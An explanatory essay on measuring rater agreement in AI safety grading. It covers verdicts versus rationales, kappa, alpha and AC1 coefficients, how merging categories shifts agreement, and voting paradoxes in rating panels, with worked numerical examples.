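# Why safety verdicts can be reliable when the reasons behind them are not

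## Verdicts, reasons and how agreement is measured

People who assess the safety of AI systems give verdicts, which are overall classifications such as safe or unsafe for a reply, harmful or not for an incident, and low or high risk for a model. Most verdicts come with a rationale, the reason the assessor gives for the verdict. Assessors can agree on the verdict but disagree on the rationale, and the size of the gap between the two levels of agreement affects how much anyone should rely on either.

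Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers a question about a blood thinner. The reply reveals another patient's name and diagnosis, then advises the user to double the dose after a missed day. Two graders mark the reply unsafe, one because it leaks private data and the other because the dosing advice is dangerous. They agree on the verdict but not on the reason. The verdict is enough to decide whether to withhold the reply, but an engineer repairing the chatbot needs the reason, because a leak of patient records and a bad source of dosing advice require different repairs. The verdict can also be right when one of the reasons is wrong. If the named patient turns out to be fictitious, the reply leaks no private data, but the dosing advice still makes it unsafe.

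"Rater" here covers both human and software graders. Developers now use large language models for much of the grading, and a model in that role is called an LLM judge.

### Three things called a rationale

"The reason" for a verdict can mean what caused an event, what justifies a judgement, or what a rater says about that judgement, and people can switch between these meanings during an argument without noticing.

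People who study AI incidents label each event with a cause, often a failure mode, which is the way the system went wrong rather than the harm that followed. Most events have many necessary conditions, but the label has room for only one. A fire started with a match also needs oxygen, but we usually call the match the cause. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts rely on this everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions", and that it is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

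The distinction is somewhat harder to draw in AI incidents. In 2025 an AI weapons detector in a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student who had it. The cause could be the detector's error or the fact that nobody checked the alert before the police responded. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, record the detector's unreliability as the primary failure because their rule is to pick the mechanism closest to the harm. They also say that the severity came from the escalation procedure. A team with a different rule could record the procedure as the primary failure without getting any facts wrong.

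A ground is the rule, principle or evidence that justifies a verdict. It can be independent of what caused an event. For example, a privacy rule makes the clinic's reply unsafe whether the name came from training data or from a database lookup. Grounds become unreliable when rules are ambiguous and when there are many of them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive language" but leaves unclear whether quoting such language for teaching breaks the rule. Two raters can read that policy in opposite ways and both be faithful to the text. When there are many rules, a rater who has found one violation has little need to look for others, because one is enough to make a reply unsafe.

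A rater's stated reason is the explanation the rater gives, which may differ from what moved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If asked, she would presumably cite obesity. Other reasons only explain an action, without favouring it or motivating the person.

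The entry is mostly about action, but the distinction also applies to grading, even when no one is corrupt. A grader may mark a reply unsafe because they dislike its tone, then cite the privacy rule because it is the obvious reason to write down. Fatigue at the end of a shift may explain a verdict without supporting it. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research in which people could not accurately report how they had reached their decisions, and note similar doubts about the reasoning that language models write out.

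### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because when raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. Agreement alone does not show validity, however, because two observers can share a prejudice.

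Two raters grading safety can easily agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose the instructions ask them to judge only the chatbot's reply. A user asks how to build a pipe bomb and the chatbot declines. Both raters judge the whole exchange, including the request, and mark the item unsafe. If they do the same with the next fifty refusals, they will agree perfectly while getting every label wrong. Oesterling and colleagues list this confusion of prompt and reply among the ordinary ways raters misunderstand the task.

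A rationale can be a cause label, a ground or a stated reason, and validity means something different for each. A cause label is valid if the factor it names did make the event happen. A ground is valid if the rule applies to the item and supports the verdict. A stated reason is valid as a report if it moved the rater, even if it is a terrible ground. High agreement between raters does not show that a rationale is valid in any of these senses. For example, raters who all follow a "closest mechanism" rule will tend to produce matching cause labels partly because they share the rule.

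Agreement also means little unless the raters worked independently. Artstein and Poesio report that content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, requires at least three raters who are chosen by explicit criteria, follow written instructions that do not change midway, and do not confer. Long-term collaborators are a poor choice because they may agree through knowing what the research is for. When raters settle disagreements by discussion or vote, the consensus label may well be better than any individual's, but it is not evidence that the raters agreed. Researchers who want both a consensus label and a measure of agreement can measure agreement before the raters confer, as Jiao and colleagues did on a sample of 150 incidents.

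### The measures

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. The counts below come from Artstein and Poesio's worked example about utterances in a dialogue, but here they stand for 100 chatbot replies.

| | Grader A: unsafe | Grader A: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader B: unsafe** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Grader B: safe** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

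The graders give the same label to 20 + 50 replies, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people choosing between safe and unsafe by coin toss would agree on about half the replies. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that the graders' label frequencies would produce by chance.

Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

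Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. In the table that is 0.3 × 0.4 for "unsafe" plus 0.7 × 0.6 for "safe", or 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, so the graders achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean the raters agree less than expected by chance. When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high.

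Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by counting pairs. If $n$ raters label item $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$, the agreement on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

A reply that two graders call unsafe and a third calls safe scores 1/3, because one of the three possible pairs agrees. Fleiss' kappa uses the average of these scores over all items as $p_o$ in Cohen's formula, and $p_e$ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the ratings. If three graders are unanimous on 70 of 100 replies and split two to one on the other 30, and 30% of all their labels are "unsafe", then average pairwise agreement is 0.80, chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.52.

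Fleiss' kappa does not quite generalise Cohen's, because it pools the raters' label frequencies while Cohen's keeps them separate. For the two graders in the table, pooling lowers the result only from 0.348 to 0.341. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the difference with an optimistic stock analyst who tends to say "buy" and a pessimistic one who tends to say "sell". The pair will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, so their advice is less reproducible, but when they do agree, it deserves more confidence. By the same logic, an "unsafe" from both a strict and a lenient grader is better evidence than an "unsafe" from two strict ones. Pooled measures are suited to assessing whether another team would get the same labels, while Cohen's kappa gives some information about whether to trust the labels on which the raters agree.

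Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers assign 0 or 1 to ten items and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, barely better than chance.

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. This matters for graded verdicts, where "low" against "high" is a bigger disagreement than "low" against "medium". In Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items, the same ratings yield an alpha of 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers at equal intervals. Alpha covers one variable at a time, so a study that records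 both a verdict and a cause needs two alphas, and a high alpha for the verdict does not show that raters agree on the cause.

Many grading forms let raters tick several reasons. Jaccard overlap compares two such sets by dividing the number of ticks they share by the number of different boxes that either rater ticked:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one grader ticks "privacy" and "medical advice" and another ticks only "medical advice", the overlap is 1/2. The two graders of the clinic's reply have an overlap of 0.

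Jaccard overlap has no correction for chance, but researchers can use $1 - J$ as alpha's measure of disagreement. They have to report that choice because it changes the result. In one annotation experiment, Artstein and Poesio got an alpha of 0.642 with Jaccard and 0.691 with Dice, a closely related overlap measure. In another, where raters marked the stretch of text that a pronoun referred to, alpha ranged from 0.12 to above 0.99 depending on the definition of disagreement.

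### How much agreement is enough

Researchers usually judge reliability by Krippendorff's thresholds. They draw firm conclusions above 0.80, draw only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, and distrust the data below 0.67. These thresholds are fairly soft conventions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 figure to a remark about practice in content analysis, where correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. Artstein and Poesio add that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

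Thresholds for acceptable agreement vary by field. A kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial" on a scale that many medical researchers use, and it is acceptable under the 0.6 threshold in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but it is too low for even a tentative conclusion in content analysis. So saying only that raters reached "acceptable agreement" tells the reader very little. Showing that a coefficient is significantly above zero doesn't help much either, because raters who have read the instructions should at least agree more often than they would by chance.

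A deeper problem with any single cut-off is that the kind of disagreement can matter more than the amount. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to simulate human raters, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network learned to ignore them, and its output matched the correct labels better than it matched the raters' labels. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so it looked more accurate than it was when tested against labels with the same bias. If the data had only a weak real pattern to learn, the network's accuracy could be overstated in this way even at a kappa above 0.8.

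This lesson applies fairly directly to safety labels. If a rater files every awkward reply under "harassment", a classifier that learns from those labels will do the same and score well against them. Reidsma and Carletta advise looking at the form of the disagreement before debating its size. Artstein separately criticizes overall agreement coefficients because they can hide differences between raters, between easy and hard items, and between parts of a mixed dataset.

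### Where the verdicts come from

Incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI from sources such as journalism, lawsuits and regulators. Three prominent ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Jiao and colleagues drew their 1,331 incidents involving children from all three. Raters who code incident reports judge what harm occurred and how the system failed, often with few technical details.

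In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find out where it misbehaves. Graders then decide whether each attempt produced an unsafe result, and may also note which policy the system violated or how it failed. When the system is an agent, a model that takes actions such as running code or sending email, graders may have to judge a long record of steps rather than a single reply.

In a model card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. In a risk report, the developer states how risky its models are and argues for that conclusion. The verdict here covers a whole model or company, and the rationale is a long argument from many pieces of evidence. Outside readers, who often cannot rerun the tests, may accept that the risk is low and still find the argument for it weak.

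## How merging categories changes agreement

A grader who labels a reply as privacy, self-harm or fraud has also judged it unsafe. Reducing these labels to a single "unsafe" verdict merges categories, which changes the agreement figures even though no grader has changed a judgement. Some of the gap between agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons therefore comes from the merging itself.

### Raw agreement cannot fall

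Two raters who gave a reply the same label still agree after categories are merged, and two who gave it different labels now agree if the merger combined those labels. Merging can therefore raise raw agreement but can't lower it, however good or bad the raters are.

Suppose two raters sort 100 chatbot replies into "safe" and three harm categories.

| How the raters labelled the reply | Replies | Same verdict? | Same category? |
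|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Both unsafe, same harm category | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Both unsafe, different harm categories | 20 | Yes | No |
| One safe, one unsafe | 10 | No | No |

Raw agreement is 90% on the verdict and 70% on the category. Both raters called the same 40 replies unsafe but put 20 of them in different categories, and those 20 account for the whole difference.

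Merging the harm categories also raises kappa in this case. Suppose the ten splits fall evenly, so that each rater calls 55 replies safe and uses each harm category 15 times. With four labels, chance agreement is 0.55² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.37, and kappa is 0.33 / 0.63, or about 0.52. With only the safe or unsafe verdict, chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 0.80. By Krippendorff's thresholds, agreement on the verdict is borderline for firm conclusions, while agreement on the categories is too low for even tentative ones.

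If the raters had picked the same harm category on all 40 replies, raw agreement would be 90% at both levels, but kappa would be about 0.84 for the categories and still 0.80 for the verdict. Raters are less likely to match by chance with four labels than with two, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

### Kappa can move either way

Some graders use a middle label, such as "controversial", for replies whose harmfulness depends on context. Anyone who needs a two-way verdict then has to merge that label with one of its neighbours. Here are two raters' labels for another 100 replies:

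| | Rater 1: unsafe (A) | Rater 1: controversial (B) | Rater 1: safe (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 2: unsafe (A)** | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| **Rater 2: controversial (B)** | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| **Rater 2: safe (C)** | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The raters often confuse "unsafe" with "controversial", but they never confuse either with "safe". The two possible mergers give very different results:

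| Labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| "Controversial" merged with "safe" (B with C) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| "Controversial" merged with "unsafe" (A with B) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Merging B with C removes no disagreements, because the raters never confused those two labels. It only raises the agreement expected by chance, which lowers kappa. Merging A with B, by contrast, removes every disagreement.

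Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that nearly every table with three or more categories has this property: some pair of categories raises kappa when merged, and some other pair lowers it. The proof is short. Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of items that one rater puts in category $i$ and the other in $j$, and $p_{i+}$ and $p_{+i}$ for the two raters' overall shares of category $i$. Merging $i$ and $j$ raises kappa exactly when

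$$\frac{p_{ij}+p_{ji}}{p_{i+}p_{+j}+p_{j+}p_{+i}} > \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}$$

The left side is how often the raters confuse these two categories, divided by how often they would confuse them by chance. The right side is the same ratio for all pairs of categories combined, and it equals 1 − κ. In the table above, the right side is 0.20 / 0.66, or 0.30. The ratio for "unsafe" and "controversial" is 0.20 / 0.18, or 1.11, so merging them raises kappa. The ratio for "controversial" and "safe" is 0, so merging them lowers kappa. Since the overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the pairs, at least one pair's ratio must be above it and at least one below it, unless all the ratios are equal.

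Merging categories can change kappa substantially. Warrens takes a table from Cohen's 1960 paper, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa is 0.492 with three descriptions and 0.308, 0.524 or 0.560 with two, depending on which two are merged. In a five-category table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, successive mergers can raise kappa from 0.182 to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282. Warrens (2012) showed in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* that the problem also affects a family of kappas for several raters.

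This matters for two kinds of cut-off. The first is the minimum kappa that a study accepts. The raters in the three-label table pass a 0.67 threshold with all their labels, fail it after one merger and score perfectly after the other. A team that chooses its categories after seeing the results can therefore often choose whether to pass. Warrens warns against improving a scale on statistical grounds alone, because the merged categories may be more reliable but no longer make sense. It is safer to choose the mergers in advance, based on how people will use the labels, and to publish the unmerged table.

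The other cut-off is the line between safe and unsafe. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on harmful prompts and graded the responses with a classifier that has a "controversial" label. For one model, Karnak 1, 19.8% of responses were failures when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 9.1% when it didn't. Kappa can show which line raters draw more consistently, but not which line is right. In the worked example, the stricter line is perfectly reliable but would still be a bad choice for a developer who wants to allow most controversial replies.

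Merging categories in real safety data can raise or lower kappa. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software specifications, collected nine LLM judgements on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. Merging "contradicted" with "unsatisfied" slightly raised average pairwise agreement, from 92.3% to 94.1%, and Fleiss' kappa, from 0.819 to 0.836. The gain was larger in a study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, in which two experts graded 1,440 model responses. Kappa was 0.60 with three safety classes and 0.71 with two.

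For their prompt labels, by contrast, merging categories lowered kappa. Two native Arabic-speaking experts independently labelled 500 prompts. Kappa was 0.89 on the full set of 12 labels and 0.82 on whether the prompt was harmful, although raw agreement rose from 91.0% to 94.4%. Of the 45 disagreements on the full set, 28 were about whether the prompt was harmful, and merging the harm categories can't remove those.

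I would not read much into that reversal, however.

The confidence intervals for the two kappas overlap. Both experts accepted or rejected the same proposed category instead of choosing one freely, which probably made their labels more alike. Abdelnasser and colleagues also caution against directly comparing kappas for label sets of different sizes.

### When nearly every item gets the same label

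Merging categories often leaves one label covering almost everything, and kappa can then fall far below raw agreement. For example, if a team tests a model only on harmful prompts and then merges the harm categories, nearly every prompt is labeled "harmful".

Suppose two raters check whether 100 category labels are valid. Both accept 91 and both reject 1. Each also rejects 4 that the other accepts. Raw agreement is 0.92, but each rater accepts 95% of the labels, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16.

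Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of items to which the raters give one of the labels. This is never above 0.5, and it shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa's estimate grows. In the example it is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.91.

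*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) reports almost this pattern in a Korean safety benchmark that combines images and text. Three researchers who had not worked on the benchmark rated 110 items, and nearly all their ratings were "valid".

| What the raters judged | Rated valid | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category assignment | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Harmfulness | 91.8% | 73.9% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
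| Cultural appropriateness | 100.0% | 98.8% | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Raw agreement and AC1 were higher for the category than for whether the item was harmful, the opposite of what is usually expected. Kappa was slightly higher for harmfulness. As in the Arabic study, the raters were checking a category that someone else had assigned, which is easier than choosing one.

Other studies show similar gaps between raw agreement and kappa. When the experts in Abdelnasser and colleagues' study identified which variety of Arabic each response used, they agreed on 98.1% of responses. Kappa was 0.42 and AC1 was 0.98, because almost all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media commentary to track AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave every item the dominant label. Kappa has to be zero in such cases. If one rater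 always answers "correct", raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of items that the other rater calls correct.

AC1 has some advantages over kappa, but it does not necessarily fix kappa's problems. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did. It also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance and doesn't give a better estimate of the same quantity.

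Suppose instead that both raters accept the same 90 of 100 labels, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. Kappa is −0.05 because they never agree on a rejection, but AC1 is still about 0.89 because they agree on the easy majority. In safety testing, the rare label is often the one the test is meant to find, so a high AC1 is not very reassuring without the number of rare cases on which the raters agreed.

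### When the whole is less reliable than its parts

Merging categories is guaranteed not to lower raw agreement only when a fixed rule converts the finer labels into the verdict. If raters instead answer "Is this reply safe?" as a separate question, they may agree on it less than on any of the specific questions.

A verdict can be less reliable than each of the checks behind it, even when a fixed rule determines how they are combined. Suppose a reply is unsafe if it breaks any of ten safety rules, and two raters agree on each rule for 97 of 100 replies. If all 30 disagreements fall on different replies, and those replies break no other rule, the raters will agree on only 70% of verdicts. This is consistent with the merging argument, because the raters' complete lists of broken rules also match on only 70 replies.

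The best direct comparison between rating whole answers and rating their parts comes from medicine. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors or language models. Three physicians rated each answer, either as a whole or one sentence at a time. The figures below are Randolph's kappa, and the sentence column has two figures because the team scored the sentences in two ways.

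| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

Rating each sentence separately improved agreement on correctness, where a physician can compare one sentence with medical knowledge. It reduced agreement on relevance, which depends on how the sentences together address the question. Agreement on whether the answer communicated risks was poor with either method. Bologna and colleagues suggest that sentence ratings are poorly suited to finding missing information, and a missing warning doesn't belong to any particular sentence. The poor agreement on risks is discouraging because that question is probably the closest of the three to a safety judgement.

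Randolph's kappa calculates chance agreement from the number of labels alone, so it doesn't adjust for the higher chance agreement expected when most sentences are correct. This could account for some of the advantage for correctness. The sentence ratings also took nearly twice as long, at about 460 seconds per answer compared with 239.

LLM judges show a similar pattern for safety, although the evidence is weaker. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) gave six judges the same responses in six languages. The judges said whether each response was safe and answered narrower questions, such as whether it contained warnings or explained its decision. On a set covering advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, five judges had alphas for safety across languages between 0.09 and 0.58, and all five were more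 consistent on both warnings and explanations. The sixth judge always gave the same safety answer, so its alpha is undefined.

Skewed labels account for some of this. One judge, Command-A, had safety answers that matched 98.7% of the time with an alpha of 0.09, while its answers about explanations matched only 83.7% of the time with an alpha of 0.67. But the broad question also let judges apply their own standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the English responses in this set unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. A judge that applies that standard can still agree with the others about whether a response contains a warning.

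Studies of other kinds of grading suggest a similar pattern. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found the highest agreement on dimensions with structured criteria and the lowest on presentation and form. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) examined practice conversations for clinical exams. Human and LLM scores on the exam checklist had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores, of 0.41 over 67 dialogues. Correlations between human raters were all close to zero when they rated the naturalness, fluency and coherence of 12 dialogues. The samples are small, and only the first comparison is between humans and an LLM.

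Checklists seem to help most when each item covers something a rater can point to in the text. They help less when the judgement depends on context or what is missing. A long checklist with an "any violation" rule can also turn many small disagreements into a large one.

### A fair comparison

Agreement on verdicts can be compared with agreement on reasons only if the same raters gave both for the same items. Otherwise, a difference could come from easier replies or better-trained raters. *SLR-Eval* meets this condition because both its agreement figures come from the same set of judgements.

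They also need to correct for chance at both levels, since raters are more likely to agree by luck with two labels than with twelve. No single coefficient is enough, so it helps to publish raw agreement and the full table of label counts too. Where categories form a hierarchy, or raters can choose several, *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) offers a generalised Fleiss' kappa. It treats each category as a yes-or-no choice, lets researchers weight the categories, and reduces to the ordinary version when the categories are exclusive, equally weighted and not nested.

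Finally, researchers should measure agreement on categories among the items that both raters called unsafe. In the first example, the category kappa of 0.52 overstates agreement about the type of harm because it includes the 50 replies that both raters called safe, which needed no harm category. On the 40 replies that both called unsafe, they chose the same category half the time. With three equally common categories, they would match a third of the time by chance, so their kappa on the type of harm is (0.50 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.25, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply is unsafe.

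Abdelnasser and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the 291 prompts that both experts called harmful and that already had a specific proposed category. For 94.2% of these prompts, the experts agreed on whether the category was right (kappa = 0.84), so in that study agreement on the category was about as high as agreement on the verdict. A harder test would hide the proposed category and have each expert choose one from the full list.

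This restriction leaves out replies that only one rater flagged, which are likely to be the borderline ones. The result therefore applies to the clearer cases, and readers also need the verdict agreement to see how many cases were unclear.

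## How different reasons lead to the same verdict

Merging categories explains how two raters who name different harms can still count as agreeing, but not why they named different harms or how they can be wrong about the harms and right about the verdict. Part of the answer is that many safety policies make a reply unsafe if it violates any one of several criteria, so a rater can name the wrong criterion and still correctly call the reply unsafe.

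### One violation is enough

Suppose a policy has three criteria, and a rater judges each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The rater gets all three right about 51% of the time (0.8³). The verdict's accuracy depends on how many criteria the reply actually violates.

| Criteria the reply violates | Verdict right | All three judgements right | Verdict right despite a mistake |
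|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 0% |
| One | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Two | 97% | 51% | 46% |
| Three | 99% | 51% | 48% |

If the reply violates all three criteria, the rater gets the verdict wrong only by missing every violation, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it violates one, the verdict is wrong only if the rater misses that violation and correctly clears the other two, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. If it violates none, a single false alarm makes the verdict wrong.

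More generally, if a rater judges each of $k$ criteria correctly with probability $p$, and the reply violates $m$ of them, the verdict is right with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m\,p^{\,k-m} \quad (m \geq 1), \qquad p^k \quad (m = 0)$$

Some correct verdicts have no true reason behind them. When a reply violates one criterion, the rater misses that violation and wrongly flags another criterion about 7% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the rater finds the real violation but also wrongly flags at least one other criterion.

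Two such raters working independently would give the same verdict 98% of the time on replies that violate all three criteria, 78% on replies that violate one, and 50% on replies that violate none, which is no better than chance. In each case, their lists of violations would match only 31% of the time. So the "any violation" rule can produce near-perfect agreement on verdicts from raters who usually disagree about which criteria were violated, provided that the replies violate enough of them.

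The rule makes the verdict on an unsafe reply more reliable than the verdict on a safe one, because few combinations of errors can overturn it. But an "unsafe" label doesn't necessarily deserve more trust than a "safe" label. Suppose that 90 of 100 replies violate nothing and the other ten violate one criterion each. The rater will flag about 44 of the harmless replies and 9 of the harmful ones, so only about one in six "unsafe" labels will be correct, compared with about 97% of the "safe" labels. A much larger share of "unsafe" labels will be correct on a test set where most replies are harmful.

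False alarms become more common as criteria are added. With ten criteria instead of three, the same rater would clear a harmless reply only 11% of the time.

### Errors that come together

A rater who misreads a reply is likely to get several criteria wrong at once, so it is often unrealistic to assume that errors are independent. Suppose a rater reads 60% of replies carefully and judges every criterion correctly. On another 20% the rater is strict and flags everything, and on the remaining 20% the rater is tired and flags nothing. The rater still judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, but the verdict is now right 80% of the time however many criteria the reply violates.

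When the rater's errors occur together rather than independently, its verdicts are much more accurate for harmless replies (80% instead of 51%) because the false alarms fall on the same few replies. But its verdicts are much less accurate for replies with three violations (80% instead of 99%) because the rater no longer has three separate chances to notice that something is wrong.

How reliable an "unsafe" verdict is depends on how raters make mistakes as well as how many they make. A checklist offers much less protection than its length suggests if a tired rater fills it in at a glance.

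### When a panel votes

A panel's collective judgments can contradict each other even when each member's judgments are consistent. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) examines this problem in appeal courts, where judges may have to settle several issues to decide one case. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) works through a typical example, a lawsuit in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

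The same thing can happen when three reviewers judge a chatbot's reply. Suppose the reply is safe only if it protects private data and gives sound medical advice.

| | Protects private data? | Gives sound advice? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1** | Yes | No | No |
| **Reviewer 2** | No | Yes | No |
| **Reviewer 3** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel withholds the reply by two votes to one if it votes on the verdict, but releases it if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results. This conflict is known as the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always better. They recommend that judges discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are, then vote on which method to use.

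List and Pettit proved that when the questions are logically connected in this way, no voting procedure can meet five reasonable demands at once: accepting any combination of consistent individual opinions, counting all voters equally, applying the same rule to every question, answering every question, and always giving consistent answers. In practice, panels usually give up voting on either the reasons or the verdict.

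The paradox also occurs with "any violation" rules, where it can be more extreme. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes three legislators who want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. They vote unanimously for protection, but each reason is rejected by two of the three. Likewise, three reviewers could unanimously call a reply unsafe even though a majority rejects each of their reasons.

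This needn't be rare. Suppose there are three possible grounds, and each voter independently accepts each one with the same probability, between 0.21 and 0.5. List shows that as the group grows, it becomes nearly certain that a majority will support the verdict while a majority rejects each ground. If one ground appeals to more than half of the voters, however, the conflict tends to disappear. Panels are therefore most likely to agree on a verdict but not its basis when there are several moderately persuasive reasons and no obvious one.

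### Right for the wrong reasons

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz used the Condorcet jury theorem to compare how likely the two ways of voting are to find the correct answer, if there is one. According to the theorem, if voters are each right with the same probability above 0.5 and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

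Their example is a university department voting on whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Each voter judges each requirement correctly with probability $p$, and the candidate meets each requirement with probability $q$. Let $P(M)$ be the probability that a majority judges one requirement correctly. If the department votes on the two requirements separately, it reaches the right conclusion for the right reasons with probability $P(M)^2$. To do the same when it votes only on tenure, it needs a majority of voters who each judged both requirements correctly, which each voter does with probability $p^2$.

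Their formulas give the following results for three voters when $q$ is 0.5.

| Each voter's accuracy on a requirement | Vote on | Right conclusion | Right for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Conclusion | 73% | 30% |
| 0.6 | Premises | 71% | 42% |
| 0.8 | Conclusion | 89% | 70% |
| 0.8 | Premises | 90% | 80% |

Voting on each requirement separately is always at least as good as voting directly on the verdict for getting the right answer for the right reasons. Whenever a majority of voters judge both requirements correctly, a majority also judges each one correctly. The reverse isn't true, because the two correct majorities may consist of different people.

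Voting on the conclusion can still be right more often overall, as it is here with the weaker voters, because it benefits more from mistakes. If a candidate is a poor teacher and a good researcher, a voter who misjudges both will still correctly vote against tenure. With an accuracy of 0.6, about 60% of the correct conclusions in the table depend on such luck. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that this advantage appears when the group is small, the voters are not very competent and the requirements are seldom met. Otherwise, voting on the premises is usually right more often.

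The results apply to safety grading because "safe only if it passes every criterion" is the same rule as "unsafe if it violates any". A small panel of mediocre graders who mostly see harmful replies might do slightly better by voting on the verdict, but trusting their explanations would be unwise.

Large panels can do badly under the same rule. List considers voters who judge each of two premises correctly with probability 0.65. When both premises are true, such a voter accepts both only 42% of the time (0.65²), so a majority vote on the conclusion will tend to reject it, and becomes more likely to do so as the panel grows. A large panel voting on whether replies are safe would therefore almost always reject safe ones, while separate votes on the criteria would almost always clear them.

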